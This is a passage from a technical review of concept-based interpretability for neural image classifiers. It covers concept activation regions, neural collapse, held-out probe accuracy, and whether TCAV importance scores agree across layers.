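Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that training a network to separate classes does not particularly encourage it to put a concept on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a layer has two channels and places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, although a line can separate any one animal from the other three. The best line puts three of the four groups on the correct side. With a third channel, the animals could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat plane could then separate any two of them from the other two.

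The concept activation region (CAR) method replaces the linear classifier with a support vector classifier that has a radial kernel. This classifies an activation by how close it is to the labelled examples, so the boundary can curve around several separate groups. The area inside the boundary is the concept activation region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared classifiers with straight and curved boundaries in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, another for heartbeat recordings, and an Inception-V3 fine-tuned to recognise 200 species of bird. People had labelled 4 concepts for the digits, such as loops, 4 for the heartbeats, and 112 for the birds, such as wing colours. They trained each classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested it on 100 new ones. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than the straight ones, especially in the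 deepest layers, and the accuracy of the curved boundaries appeared to rise with depth. For the birds, some classifiers at the two earliest layers tested were not significantly better than chance.

A drop in linear accuracy at a late layer therefore does not prove that the layer has lost the concept. A more flexible classifier only partly solves this problem, because its accuracy depends on its own capacity as well as on the layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement about which classifier to use. Some researchers want the simplest possible one, so that they can credit its success to the layer, while others want the most expressive one, because a weak classifier underestimates the information in the layer.

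The choice of concepts may also explain part of the rise. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked concepts that they could clearly associate with the classes. A handwritten 0 has a loop and a 1 does not, so a layer that separates the digits better will usually also separate loops from non-loops better. The same rise need not occur for a concept that appears in only some images of a class.

### Discovered clusters in a digit classifier

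*In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš, 2025) used CAR classifiers to compare labelled and discovered concepts in the same networks. Bíla and Farkaš trained three-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At each layer, they trained one classifier for each of four labelled concepts. They also grouped the layer's activations without fixing the number of clusters in advance, using agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. For each cluster, they trained a classifier to predict whether an activation belonged to it.

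On test data, the average accuracy was higher for the clusters than for the labelled concepts, and both averages rose towards the output. Bíla and Farkaš plot these results but don't give numerical values for the accuracies or say how many clusters there were.

The clusters' advantage comes partly from how they are made. Clustering groups points by their closeness in the same activations that the classifier later uses, whereas a person labels images without seeing the activations. For example, a clustering algorithm that has to form two groups from 1,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 will cut them somewhere, perhaps near 0.5. A classifier trained on the result will assign almost every new number to the correct side of the cut, even though the numbers form no natural groups. If the labels came from coin flips instead, its accuracy would be about 50%. Bíla and Farkaš similarly explain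 that a cluster naturally contains points that lie close together, while the examples of a labelled concept can be scattered.

The rise with depth is not a consequence of the method in the same way, but it is hard to interpret for the clusters because they are found anew at each layer, whereas the labelled concepts stay the same. The clusters at the third layer might simply be the ten digits. Bíla and Farkaš connect the rise to the idea that classes are tangled together at the input and gradually separate towards the output, which would fit that reading.

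The study is a pilot, with work on colour images planned next. It measures the trend with depth at only three layers, and its images of digits have no colours, backgrounds or wheels. The averages also don't show whether a network separates two clusters within the same digit, which is closer to what an analyst needs from a method like ACE.

Linear classification accuracy can also rise with depth in larger networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports an almost steady rise across the layers of ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, both for 300 classes and for the coarser division into animals and objects. It also notes that a classifier trained with labels can divide data of uniform density, in which a clustering algorithm would find no gaps.

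### Neural collapse

Researchers often keep training an image classifier after it labels every training image correctly. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports that during this phase, the last-layer activations of each class converge towards their mean, while the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. The paper calls this process neural collapse.

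A common measure of the first effect compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, write it as

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations around their own class's mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which here plays the role of division, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The value approaches zero as the classes collapse.

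The training objective does not reward a network for keeping concepts within a class apart. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows this by splitting the loss of a network trained on fine labels into the loss for the coarse labels and a second term for mistakes within each coarse class. Imagine a network that gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 of showing a police van and, if it is one, a probability of 0.75 of showing it at night. When both are correct, the fine-grained loss is

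$$-\log(0.8 \times 0.75) = -\log 0.8 - \log 0.75.$$

A network trained only to recognise police vans has just the first term, so it can treat vans by day and by night alike without penalty. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly describes collapse as suppressing all information about a class other than its label.

Complete collapse would merge the two concepts. Real networks don't collapse completely, so whether the concepts merge depends on how far apart they are relative to their spread. The table shows invented numbers for vans by day and by night. The accuracy is Φ(*d*/2*s*), where *d* is the distance between the two concepts' centres and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of each concept. This formula assumes that each concept's activations follow a normal distribution along the line between the centres and that the classifier cuts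 halfway.

| Invented case | Distance between the two concepts | Spread of each concept | Distance to the nearest other class | Accuracy in telling the two concepts apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4 | 2 | 6 | 84% |
| Last layer, concepts merge | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 60% |
| Last layer, concepts stay apart | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20 | 99% |

Both versions of the last layer look collapsed, because the class is tiny compared with its distance from neighbouring classes. The version that keeps the concepts apart even has less variation within the class than the other. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a low NC<sub>1</sub> whether the concepts have merged.

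Shrinking the distances within a class also does not by itself affect discovery there. ACE clusters the segments of one class at a time, and k-means returns the same clusters if every distance is a hundred times smaller. ACE would have trouble only if the distance between concepts shrank faster than the spread within each concept. A method that clustered many classes together would be more affected by the shrinking, because the distances between classes would dominate.

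### How much detail survives collapse

Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding known distinctions from a network. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it showed neural collapse. Within each merged class, they compressed the last-layer activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that preserves neighbourhoods, and split the result into two clusters with k-means. A linear classifier trained on these ten clusters recognised the original ten classes in the test images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on the original labels. (They had to work out which cluster corresponded to which class, and report the best match.)

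However, an airplane and a dog differ more than most concepts within a real class do. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five similar classes. In the last layer, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but both pairs remained visibly apart from some of the other classes in their groups. The classes separated much better when the researchers assigned them to groups at random. By analogy, wheels and lettering might remain distinct in the last layer while calm and wavy water merge. Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings.

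Examining a layer or two earlier may not avoid the problem. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker et al., 2023) reports some collapse in most intermediate layers, typically more in deeper ones. Almost all of the reduction in variation within classes occurred in the shallower layers, while the angles between the class means kept growing with depth.

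Other networks hardly collapse. *The Sign Code* (2026) examines feed-forward networks of many widths and depths, trained for 80 epochs on photographs of house numbers. In most of these networks, scatter within classes was still larger than scatter between classes after training. Different measures of variation can also give conflicting results. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) builds a map of connections for each class at each layer and reports that these maps become more variable within a class during the phase of training when the activations collapse.

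Collapse may also be confined to the images used in training. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it did not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ACE starts from training photographs, where collapse should be strongest, but it cuts them into segments and surrounds each with grey. The network never saw such images in training, so we cannot infer how tightly the segments cluster from measurements of collapse on whole photographs.

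### Measurements of details that vary within a class

Work on recognising individuals provides a more direct test, because each person or animal acts as a class and some attributes change between photographs. *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three transformers that match photographs of the same person. It used 704,999 frames of 2,077 people and a small trained network to estimate how much information each layer contains about several attributes. Yaw, the direction in which the body is turned, varies far more between photographs of one person than body mass index (BMI) does.

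In all three models, the estimate for yaw peaked in the middle layers and fell in the last one, while the estimate for BMI grew with depth. In one of them, PFD, the yaw estimate dropped from about 0.75 to 0.4, and the BMI estimate rose from about 0.6 to more than 1.2. One would expect this pattern if the last layers removed variation within an identity and kept the information that helps tell people apart.

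The pattern did not hold on a second dataset of 251 people filmed in visible light and infrared. The estimates for yaw, pitch and BMI all rose steadily with depth in a model trained only on visible-light images from outside this dataset. One possible reason is that the model suppresses yaw mainly on images like those in its training data. Pal and colleagues also had to estimate the poses in this dataset with software, which adds noise.

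The estimates probably rise because BMI becomes easier for the small network to extract in deeper layers, or because the features taken from the earlier layers left out some information. The rise does not mean that deeper layers contain more information about BMI, since each layer computes its activation from the previous one and cannot add information about the photograph. The estimates are therefore closer to a measure of separability than to a measure of the information in each layer.

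Distinctions that the training task does not need can fade in ordinary classifiers as well. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell in the last layers. The drop began at a later layer when the original task had more classes, presumably because the network had to preserve more distinctions.

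When classes have become harder to separate linearly by the last layer, a nonlinear classifier may not separate them much better. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear classifiers on corrupted CIFAR images. The nonlinear classifiers did better, particularly at the third-to-last layer, but brought little or no average improvement at the last layer.

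Some irrelevant details still survive to the final layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the highest final-layer logits of vision-language models often predicted the number or colour of background objects well above chance. These models score every word in a large vocabulary, which leaves more room for such details than five or ten class scores. All of these measurements concern labelled attributes or classes, and an attribute that a classifier can still detect may be too faint for a discovery method to find.

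### Why only held-out accuracy counts

A layer with a grid of 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels produces 100,352 numbers for each image. With 100 example images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. This is possible for $N$ points in $D$ dimensions if $D$ is at least $N - 1$ and the points have no special alignment, so 99 dimensions are enough for 100 images.

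Cover's theorem gives the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate when there are fewer dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{D} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For 100 points in general position, a linear classifier can separate exactly half of all possible two-way labelings in 49 dimensions, and roughly one in a billion in 20. At the layer above, it can separate all of them. An analyst could therefore decide which images to label "striped" by flipping a coin and still get a CAV with perfect training accuracy at that layer. On new images, the classifier would be right about half the time.

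The gap between training and unseen data also appears with real concepts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to read the sex and age of gorillas from a network that identifies individual animals. It measured separability by the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random male above a random female (or an adult above a younger animal), so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC reached 1.00 for both concepts on the training images. On gorillas that neither the classifier nor the network had seen in training, the best values were 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. Separability increased towards the later layers.

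Crabbé and van der Schaar use Cover's theorem to explain why linear classifiers did relatively badly in deep layers, which have fewer dimensions. The theorem can only be part of the explanation, because it concerns the training examples, while they measured accuracy on held-out ones. Extra dimensions make it easier to fit the training labels but do not by themselves help with new images.

The held-out images must also not share incidental features, such as the enclosure, with the training images. Nolting and colleagues repeated their test on 13 polar bears, but two of the zoos had only females, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the enclosure instead of the bear's sex. Holding out one bear at a time does not prevent this if the training set includes another bear from the same zoo, so they also held out whole zoos. The AUROC was then 1.0, but this result came from only two bears,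 and they treat it as preliminary.

Small test sets also limit comparisons between layers. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two layers on a single concept is weak evidence that the layers differ. Very high accuracies don't help rank layers either. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median held-out accuracy of 0.999 for 164 concepts at one layer of a fully trained language model, against 0.50 with shuffled labels. The control shows that the classifiers had found something real, but so many scores were near the maximum that accuracy could not rank the model's 24 layers.

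### Readable concepts that do not affect the output

A classifier can detect a concept perfectly from a layer's activations even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Suppose the last layer has two channels, the zebra logit depends only on the first, and the second is 5 for striped images and 0 for all others. The CAV for stripes is then (0, 1) and its accuracy is 100%, but moving the activations along it doesn't change the zebra logit. CAVs for the same concept can also be highly accurate at two layers but have contradictory TCAV scores, so a method that picks the layer with the highest accuracy may not pick the one where the concept affects the output most.

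This affects how to read TCAR, the importance score that Crabbé and van der Schaar propose, which is the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They compared it with the share of examples that show the concept according to human labels, and found correlations of 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. They also criticize TCAV for linking American crows with yellow wings. But the TCAR score makes no use of the network above the layer. It measures how often a concept is present, while TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

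Nolting and colleagues tested whether their network used the information about sex that the classifiers detected. They shifted its activations along the sex direction at an intermediate layer and checked which other gorillas the network then ranked as most similar to the one in the photograph. At a moderate strength, 24% of the photographs switched from a same-sex match to an opposite-sex match, compared with less than 4% for shifts in random directions. Fewer than 1% of the photographs produced final outputs outside the network's normal range.

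Age was almost as easy to read from the activations as sex, but steps along its direction had a substantial effect only when they were large enough to push many outputs outside that range. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas with the same age label form tighter clusters, which makes it harder to move an activation between groups without damaging it. The weaker effect therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores age, but the two concepts' similar AUROCs didn't predict the difference in effect.

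## Importance scores for the same concept at different layers

A concept can get opposite TCAV scores at two layers even when an analyst can read it almost perfectly from both. Nicolson and colleagues tested how often this happens with labelled concepts. They changed only the layer and kept the example images the same, so the images cannot explain the differences they found.

### A dataset with a known answer

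Nobody knows how much an ImageNet classifier ought to rely on stripes, so when the importance scores for stripes differ between two layers, it is hard to tell which score is misleading. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built Elements, a generator of artificial images with four objects each. Every object has a colour, shape and texture, and also varies in size, brightness and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus and cross) and three textures (solid, spots and stripes).

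Each class is a combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and an image belongs to every class for which it contains a matching object. The network has to work out which object has which property, because an image with stripes on one object and a triangle elsewhere may not contain a striped triangle. A network with six convolutional layers reached a validation accuracy of 99.98% on this task, so Nicolson and colleagues treat the class definitions as the ground truth for how it uses the concepts. For "solid red squares", the concepts "solid", "red" and "square" should raise the class score, and all others should lower it or make no difference.

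To train a CAV for "cross", they generated images with four crosses of random colours and textures, and compared them with ordinary images from the dataset. They repeated this with 30 different random sets at each layer. They left out the second layer, where shapes and textures were harder to read, and the last, where a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. The classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate on held-out images at every remaining layer.

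For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score of "cross" was above the null score at the fourth layer and below it at the fifth. The fourth layer's score is misleading, because the class is defined by squares and a cross is never a square. Someone who examined only that layer would have drawn the wrong conclusion even though the CAV was accurate.

### The same test on photographs

The ImageNet test used eight of the later blocks of a ResNet-50, from layer3.0 (stage 3, block 0) to layer4.1 (stage 4, block 1). "Striped" was readable with over 96% accuracy at every block. At the earlier blocks, the concept's TCAV scores suggested that the classes "tiger" and "leopard" were not sensitive to stripes. At layer4.1, the scores for both classes rose sharply and indicated that stripes had a positive influence.

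The late score seems more plausible for tigers. But leopards have spots, so the direction at layer4.1 may stand for patterned fur in general. Without a known answer, we can't tell from the scores alone.

Nicolson and colleagues found another contradiction in a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Some photographs of skin lesions include a ruler, which a network might wrongly learn to associate with cancer. The score for "ruler" was above the null at layer3.4 and below it at layer4.2. The accuracy of the two sets of CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so it gave no reason to prefer either layer. The two scores also measure different things. Only linear steps follow layer4.2, so the score there is a share of CAVs, whereas the score at layer3.4 is mostly a share of images.

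### The consistency error

TCAV scores compare the layers only through the final output. To compare the CAVs more directly, Nicolson and colleagues measured how far they are from meeting the definition of layer consistency. With *f* again as the part of the network between the layers, the consistency error for one image is

$$\epsilon = \left\| f(a + v_1) - \left(f(a) + v_2\right) \right\|.$$

An error of zero means the two steps match exactly for that image. Other values are hard to interpret without a comparison, so Nicolson and colleagues kept $v_1$ fixed and tried several alternatives for $v_2$.

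The lower bound comes from a vector optimised by gradient descent, which starts from an ordinary CAV and adjusts it until the error stops falling. Runs from different starting points ended with almost the same error, which suggests that no vector would do much better. The upper end comes from CAVs that separate one set of random images from another, and from vectors with random entries.

They also tried a projected vector, $f(v_1)$, which treats $v_1$ as if it were an activation. Its error would be zero if $f$ preserved addition. This condition is stricter than consistency, because even a linear step with a constant, $f(a) = Ma + b$, turns $v_1$ into $Mv_1 + b$, while the consistent direction is $Mv_1$. A non-zero error is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency.

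The error for the ordinary "striped" CAVs lay between the errors for the optimised and random vectors. The CAVs at the two layers therefore matched better than random directions do, but training them separately did not produce the best available match. Even the optimised vector left some error, as expected if the network between the layers is nonlinear. Step length does not explain the result, because the smallest error was not substantially lower when Nicolson and colleagues held the first step at 1% of the typical activation length and varied the second from 0 to 2%.

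### How often the layers disagree

The examples of "cross" and "striped" show that layers can disagree but not how common this is. Nicolson and colleagues therefore defined a layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. If *m* of *L* layers have a TCAV score above their own null score, it is

$$S = \left| 2\left(\frac{m}{L} - 0.5\right) \right|.$$

If four of five layers are above the null, the score is |2(0.8 − 0.5)| = 0.6. The score is also 0.6 if only one of five is above it, because the other four agree on a negative influence. The score is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the null and 0 if they split evenly.

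The Elements results come from a simpler version of the dataset with 10 concepts and 69 classes. The ImageNet results cover 16 concepts, such as "striped", "road" and "water", and six classes: zebra, leopard, tiger, car wheel, acoustic guitar and academic gown. All the concepts are labelled.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
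| Pairs with complete disagreement (score 0) | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If each of eight layers were equally likely to fall above or below the null, independently of the others, the mean consistency score would be 0.27, and 27% of pairs would split evenly. The layers of the trained networks agreed far more often. A randomly chosen layer would differ from the majority for about 8% of the Elements pairs and 7% of the ImageNet pairs. The chance is higher for the pairs in the bottom row, where at least a quarter of the layers were in the minority.

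These averages depend on which concepts and classes the researchers chose, and on which layers they counted. Nicolson and colleagues describe the score as a measure of agreement between significant TCAV scores, which would leave out many borderline cases. (They also report 7 ImageNet pairs with a score below 0.2, although only 2 had a score of exactly 0. This is possible only if some pairs had fewer than eight layers, because four of seven gives 0.14, while eight layers allow nothing between 0 and 0.25.)

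The consistency score measures agreement in direction and ignores size. Suppose the null is 0.5 and a concept scores 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.98 at five layers. Its consistency score is 1, although the last layer suggests a much stronger influence than the rest. A concept that scores 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 gets only 0.2, although all five layers suggest almost no influence. (A table published with GCAV, a method that merges CAVs from several layers, covers the variation in size.)

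Scores can also agree across layers and still be wrong, if the CAVs at those layers mix up the same concepts. In a second version of Elements, only triangles could be red, and the score of "red" for the class "striped triangles" was high at several layers. The class does not depend on colour, and the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not use red to identify them. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar.

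In the melanoma network, many TCAV scores for medical concepts were consistent across layers, even though the classifiers for those concepts were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives. Using images labelled as lacking the concept as negatives raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often the most similar. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores for the medical concepts.

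### Differences that come from sampling

Two TCAV scores can differ even if they come from the same layer, because each depends on the random images used to train the CAV. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the CAVs change, using 60 images of each labelled concept and 30 different sets of 60 random images. With the usual linear classifiers, two CAVs for the same concept at the same layer had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.34 in Inception-V3.

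FastCAV, their faster alternative, needs no classifier training. It averages the activations of the concept images and subtracts the average $\hat\mu$ of all the images, concept and random together:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} \left(g_l(x) - \hat\mu\right),$$

where $D_c$ is the set of concept images. This raised the similarity to 0.82 in ResNet-50 and 0.80 in Inception-V3, at about the same accuracy. It also cut the average time per CAV in ResNet-50 from 135 seconds to about one, which makes it more practical to examine every layer.

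If unstable CAVs alone caused the differences between layers, a more stable method should shrink them. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared TCAV scores from FastCAV and standard CAVs across the layers of GoogLeNet for the class "ladybug". Both methods ranked "polka-dotted" first in the earlier layers, and both found "striped" more important than "zigzagged", especially in the later ones. The researchers suspect that the network responds to blades of grass in the photographs. In most cases, the FastCAV scores varied less between repetitions. Because the two methods show similar patterns, sampling is a less likely explanation for the differences between layers, at least in this example. However, both methods use the same gradients, so they would share any errors caused by them.

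### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed differs between networks, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts to recalculate it for each new layer, network or implementation. They fitted the variance of a single run's TCAV score with the curve $a/N + b$, where *N* is the number of random images. For visual concepts in ResNet-50, *a* was 0.0396 and *b* was 0.00134 at layer2, while *a* was 0.0784 and *b* was 0.00058 at layer3. With 50 random images, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about 0.046 at both layers.

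From these variances one can estimate how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

$$s = \frac{7.85\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

runs at each layer, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of a single run. The table applies this formula to ResNet-50 and to BERT, a language model that Wenkmann and Garreau tested on film reviews with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts.

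| True difference between the two scores | Runs per layer, ResNet-50 (layer2 and layer3) | Runs per layer, BERT (encoder layers 2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 131 |
| 0.02 | 85 | 817 |

The smallest numbers of runs are slightly too low, because the analyst must also estimate the variance from those same few runs. With the 30 runs that Nicolson and colleagues used, an analyst could detect differences of about 0.03 in the ResNet-50 example and 0.10 in the BERT example. Their ImageNet layers were mostly later ones and may have had different variances.

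An analyst can often do fewer runs by using the same random images at both layers and comparing the scores run by run. This helps if a given set of images tends to shift both scores in the same direction. Comparing every pair among eight layers takes 28 tests, and one or two of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The analyst also has to test the difference between two layers' scores directly, because the scores can be close together even when only one differs significantly from the null.

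### Why more runs may not be enough

Repeating the procedure makes the average score more precise, but the average can still differ between two layers just because one is noisier. In the model of Schnoor and colleagues, the expected score depends on the ratio of a concept's true effect *μ* to the noise *σ*. Suppose *μ* is the same at two layers but *σ* is twice as large at the second, so that *μ*/*σ* is 0.1 at the first and 0.05 at the second. With 100 examples per CAV, the expected scores are 0.84 and 0.69, and more runs would not remove this difference.

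This is partly why researchers disagree about how to use a fixed number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau would divide them among several runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier and pull the expected score towards 0.5. For a concept with *μ*/*σ* = 0.1, splitting 400 examples among ten CAVs lowers the expected score from 0.98 to 0.74. A comparison of layers should at least use the same number of examples per CAV at each layer. It is also worth checking whether the gap between the layers persists with more examples per CAV.

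The smoothed score that Schnoor and colleagues propose, α-TCAV, takes the noise into account for each image separately. It divides the directional derivative $S_i$ by its standard deviation $\tau_i$ over possible CAVs and averages the result over the *m* images of the class:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

A derivative of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.84, and one of 0.01 with the same standard deviation contributes 0.54. Ordinary TCAV would count both as 1. In tests with ten labelled attributes and ten classes of birds, ordinary TCAV was the most variable method at every sample size, while the smoothed scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order. The tests did not compare layers, so it is unclear how many contradictions like the one for "cross" smoothing would remove.

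### Gradient noise and distance from the output

Fel and colleagues argue that gradients are noisier at layers farther from the output, where "noisy" means that the gradient can change greatly between very similar images. More random images would not remove this noise. Every ReLU above a layer switches part of the gradient on or off, and an early layer has more ReLUs above it. The argument builds on work about gradients with respect to pixels, for which this kind of noise is well known.

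In a simple model of the noise, the derivatives for a class's images are normally distributed around an average effect. If their standard deviation is four times the average, 60% of them are positive, and if it is half the average, 98% are. A TCAV score could therefore jump from 0.60 to 0.98 near the output without any change in the average effect. This might explain the result for "striped" in tigers, whose score rose sharply with only one block of the network remaining. Testing this would require the sizes of the derivatives, which the TCAV score ignores. Symmetrical scatter cannot explain the contradiction for "cross", because it can pull a score towards 0.5 but not past it.

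The variances that Wenkmann and Garreau report show no clear trend with depth. With logistic regression, scores in ResNet-50 varied more at layer2 than at layer3 when more than about 50 random images were used, and less when fewer were used. With hinge loss, they varied more at layer3 regardless of the number of images. These results do not refute the argument of Fel and colleagues, which concerns how the gradient changes between similar inputs, because the variances measure how the score changes with the random images. But they do show that scores from an early layer are not always less repeatable.

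### Sobol indices

The total Sobol index, which Fel and colleagues use instead of TCAV, needs no gradients. If one multiplies the strength of each concept *i* by a random number $M_i$ and calls the resulting output *Y*, the index of the concept is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. To compute it, one holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the output varies with concept *i*, averages this over many settings of the others, and divides by the total variance.

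For example, an output might be 1 if both a wheel and a window are present and 0 otherwise. If each multiplier is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output is 1 a quarter of the time and its variance is 3/16. Adding or removing the wheel gives a variance of 1/4 when the window is present and 0 when it is absent, which averages to 1/8. The wheel's index is therefore (1/8)/(3/16), or 2/3, and the window's is the same. The indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two concepts.

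The index can also detect an effect that a derivative misses. If the class score stops rising once a wheel is clearly visible, the derivative there is zero, even though removing the wheel would lower the score. However, the index ignores the direction of an effect, so a concept that raises the class score at one layer and lowers it at the next may get the same index at both, in which case the contradiction for "cross" would not show up.

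Sobol indices from two layers are also not on a common scale, because each is a share of the variance at its own layer, and that variance depends on which other concepts are in the set. If a wheel concept has an index of 0.5 at both layers, it accounts for half the variance at each, but the variance may be much larger at one layer than at the other.

The deletion and insertion curves in CRAFT do not solve this problem. When the layer and concepts are fixed, only the order of removal differs, so a faster fall in the output means that one estimator ranked the concepts better than another. Changing the layer also changes the concepts. Suppose four concepts at one layer each contribute a quarter of the output, while at another layer one of four contributes all of it. Even with a perfect ranking at both layers, the first curve falls gradually, with an area of 0.5 under it, and the second drops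 to zero after the first removal, with an area of 0.125. Because a lower area counts as better, the second layer appears to do better, even though the importance scores are equally good at both.

### Two ways to interpret a disagreement

Contradictory scores may result from a flaw in the TCAV score itself. Schnoor and colleagues attribute them to its hard threshold at zero, which makes the scores of nearly neutral concepts unstable. If this is right, most disagreements should involve concepts with weak effects and become rarer with more examples or a smoother score.

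Nicolson and colleagues suggest instead that the scores may all be accurate but measure different things, because each layer represents different components of the same concept. They call this speculation, but offer some visual evidence. They started from random noise and gradually changed the image to raise the dot product between its activation and a CAV. For "car", the images made using earlier layers of ResNet-50 contained many square, box-like shapes, while those made using later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. If the CAVs differ in this way, the early-layer score measures whether boxy shapes support a class, and the late-layer score measures whether parts of cars do.

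The same could be true of "cross" in Elements. Perhaps the fourth layer's CAV responds to sharp corners, which squares also have, and the fifth layer's CAV responds to the whole shape. An analyst could test this by generating objects that have such corners but are neither crosses nor squares. If the CAV for these objects also scores above the null at the fourth layer, the positive score for "cross" probably measures the importance of corners, not crosses.

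The two interpretations overlap. By the chain rule, a small step along the early CAV has the same effect on the output as the change it causes at the later layer. Once enough runs have ruled out sampling noise, contradictory scores therefore mean that the two CAVs affect the output differently. That difference may still be accidental. For example, the CAV for "red" pointed partly towards triangles because of how the training images combined colours and shapes, though few people would consider triangles part of the concept "red".

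Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers. If a concept's scores differ between layers, which averaging would hide, the analyst has reason to check what each CAV responds to before drawing a conclusion about the concept.

### From labelled to discovered concepts

The definition of consistency, the consistency error and the layer consistency score apply equally to discovered concepts. The problems with sampling and gradients also arise whenever an analyst trains CAVs on a cluster. The percentages do not apply to discovered concepts, because they describe concepts that people chose and illustrated with clean examples, whereas an algorithm may return clusters that mix several things or that no one can name.

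Schmalwasser and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3 with both kinds of CAV, which gives one indication of how uncertain the scores of discovered concepts are. For the class "lionfish", the most important concept was a group of striped patches either way, with a TCAV score of 0.78 for FastCAV and 0.73 for the usual classifiers. A difference of 0.05 between two layers would be no larger than this difference between two ways of computing the CAV at one layer. ACE's clusters of 40 segments also fall short of the 60 or more examples per concept that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend based on the accuracy of the CAVs.

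Another disadvantage of using clusters to compare the same concept across layers is that the algorithm chose their members for lying close together at one layer. The same segments may be more scattered at every other layer, in which case a CAV trained there is likely to be noisier and its score closer to 0.5. The concept could then seem most important at the layer where the analyst found it, even if the network relies on it equally throughout. Analysts can check for this by taking clusters from each of two layers and scoring them all at both. If every cluster scores highest at the layer where it was found, the pattern probably comes from how the algorithm selected the examples.

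## What is found when discovery is repeated at every layer

Repeating discovery at each layer can reveal patterns that exist at only one depth, but the algorithm's settings can also affect which concepts it finds. A method may return smaller concepts at early layers because the network represents smaller patterns there, or because the method cuts the images into smaller pieces.

Repeating discovery at every layer is about as old as concept research itself. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) describes clusters for each object class at each layer of a convolutional network. Most clusters matched one to four similar-looking parts, such as a vehicle's side window and front window. Researchers have since also tried to measure how the concepts at one layer contribute to those at the next.

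### The Visual Concept Connectome

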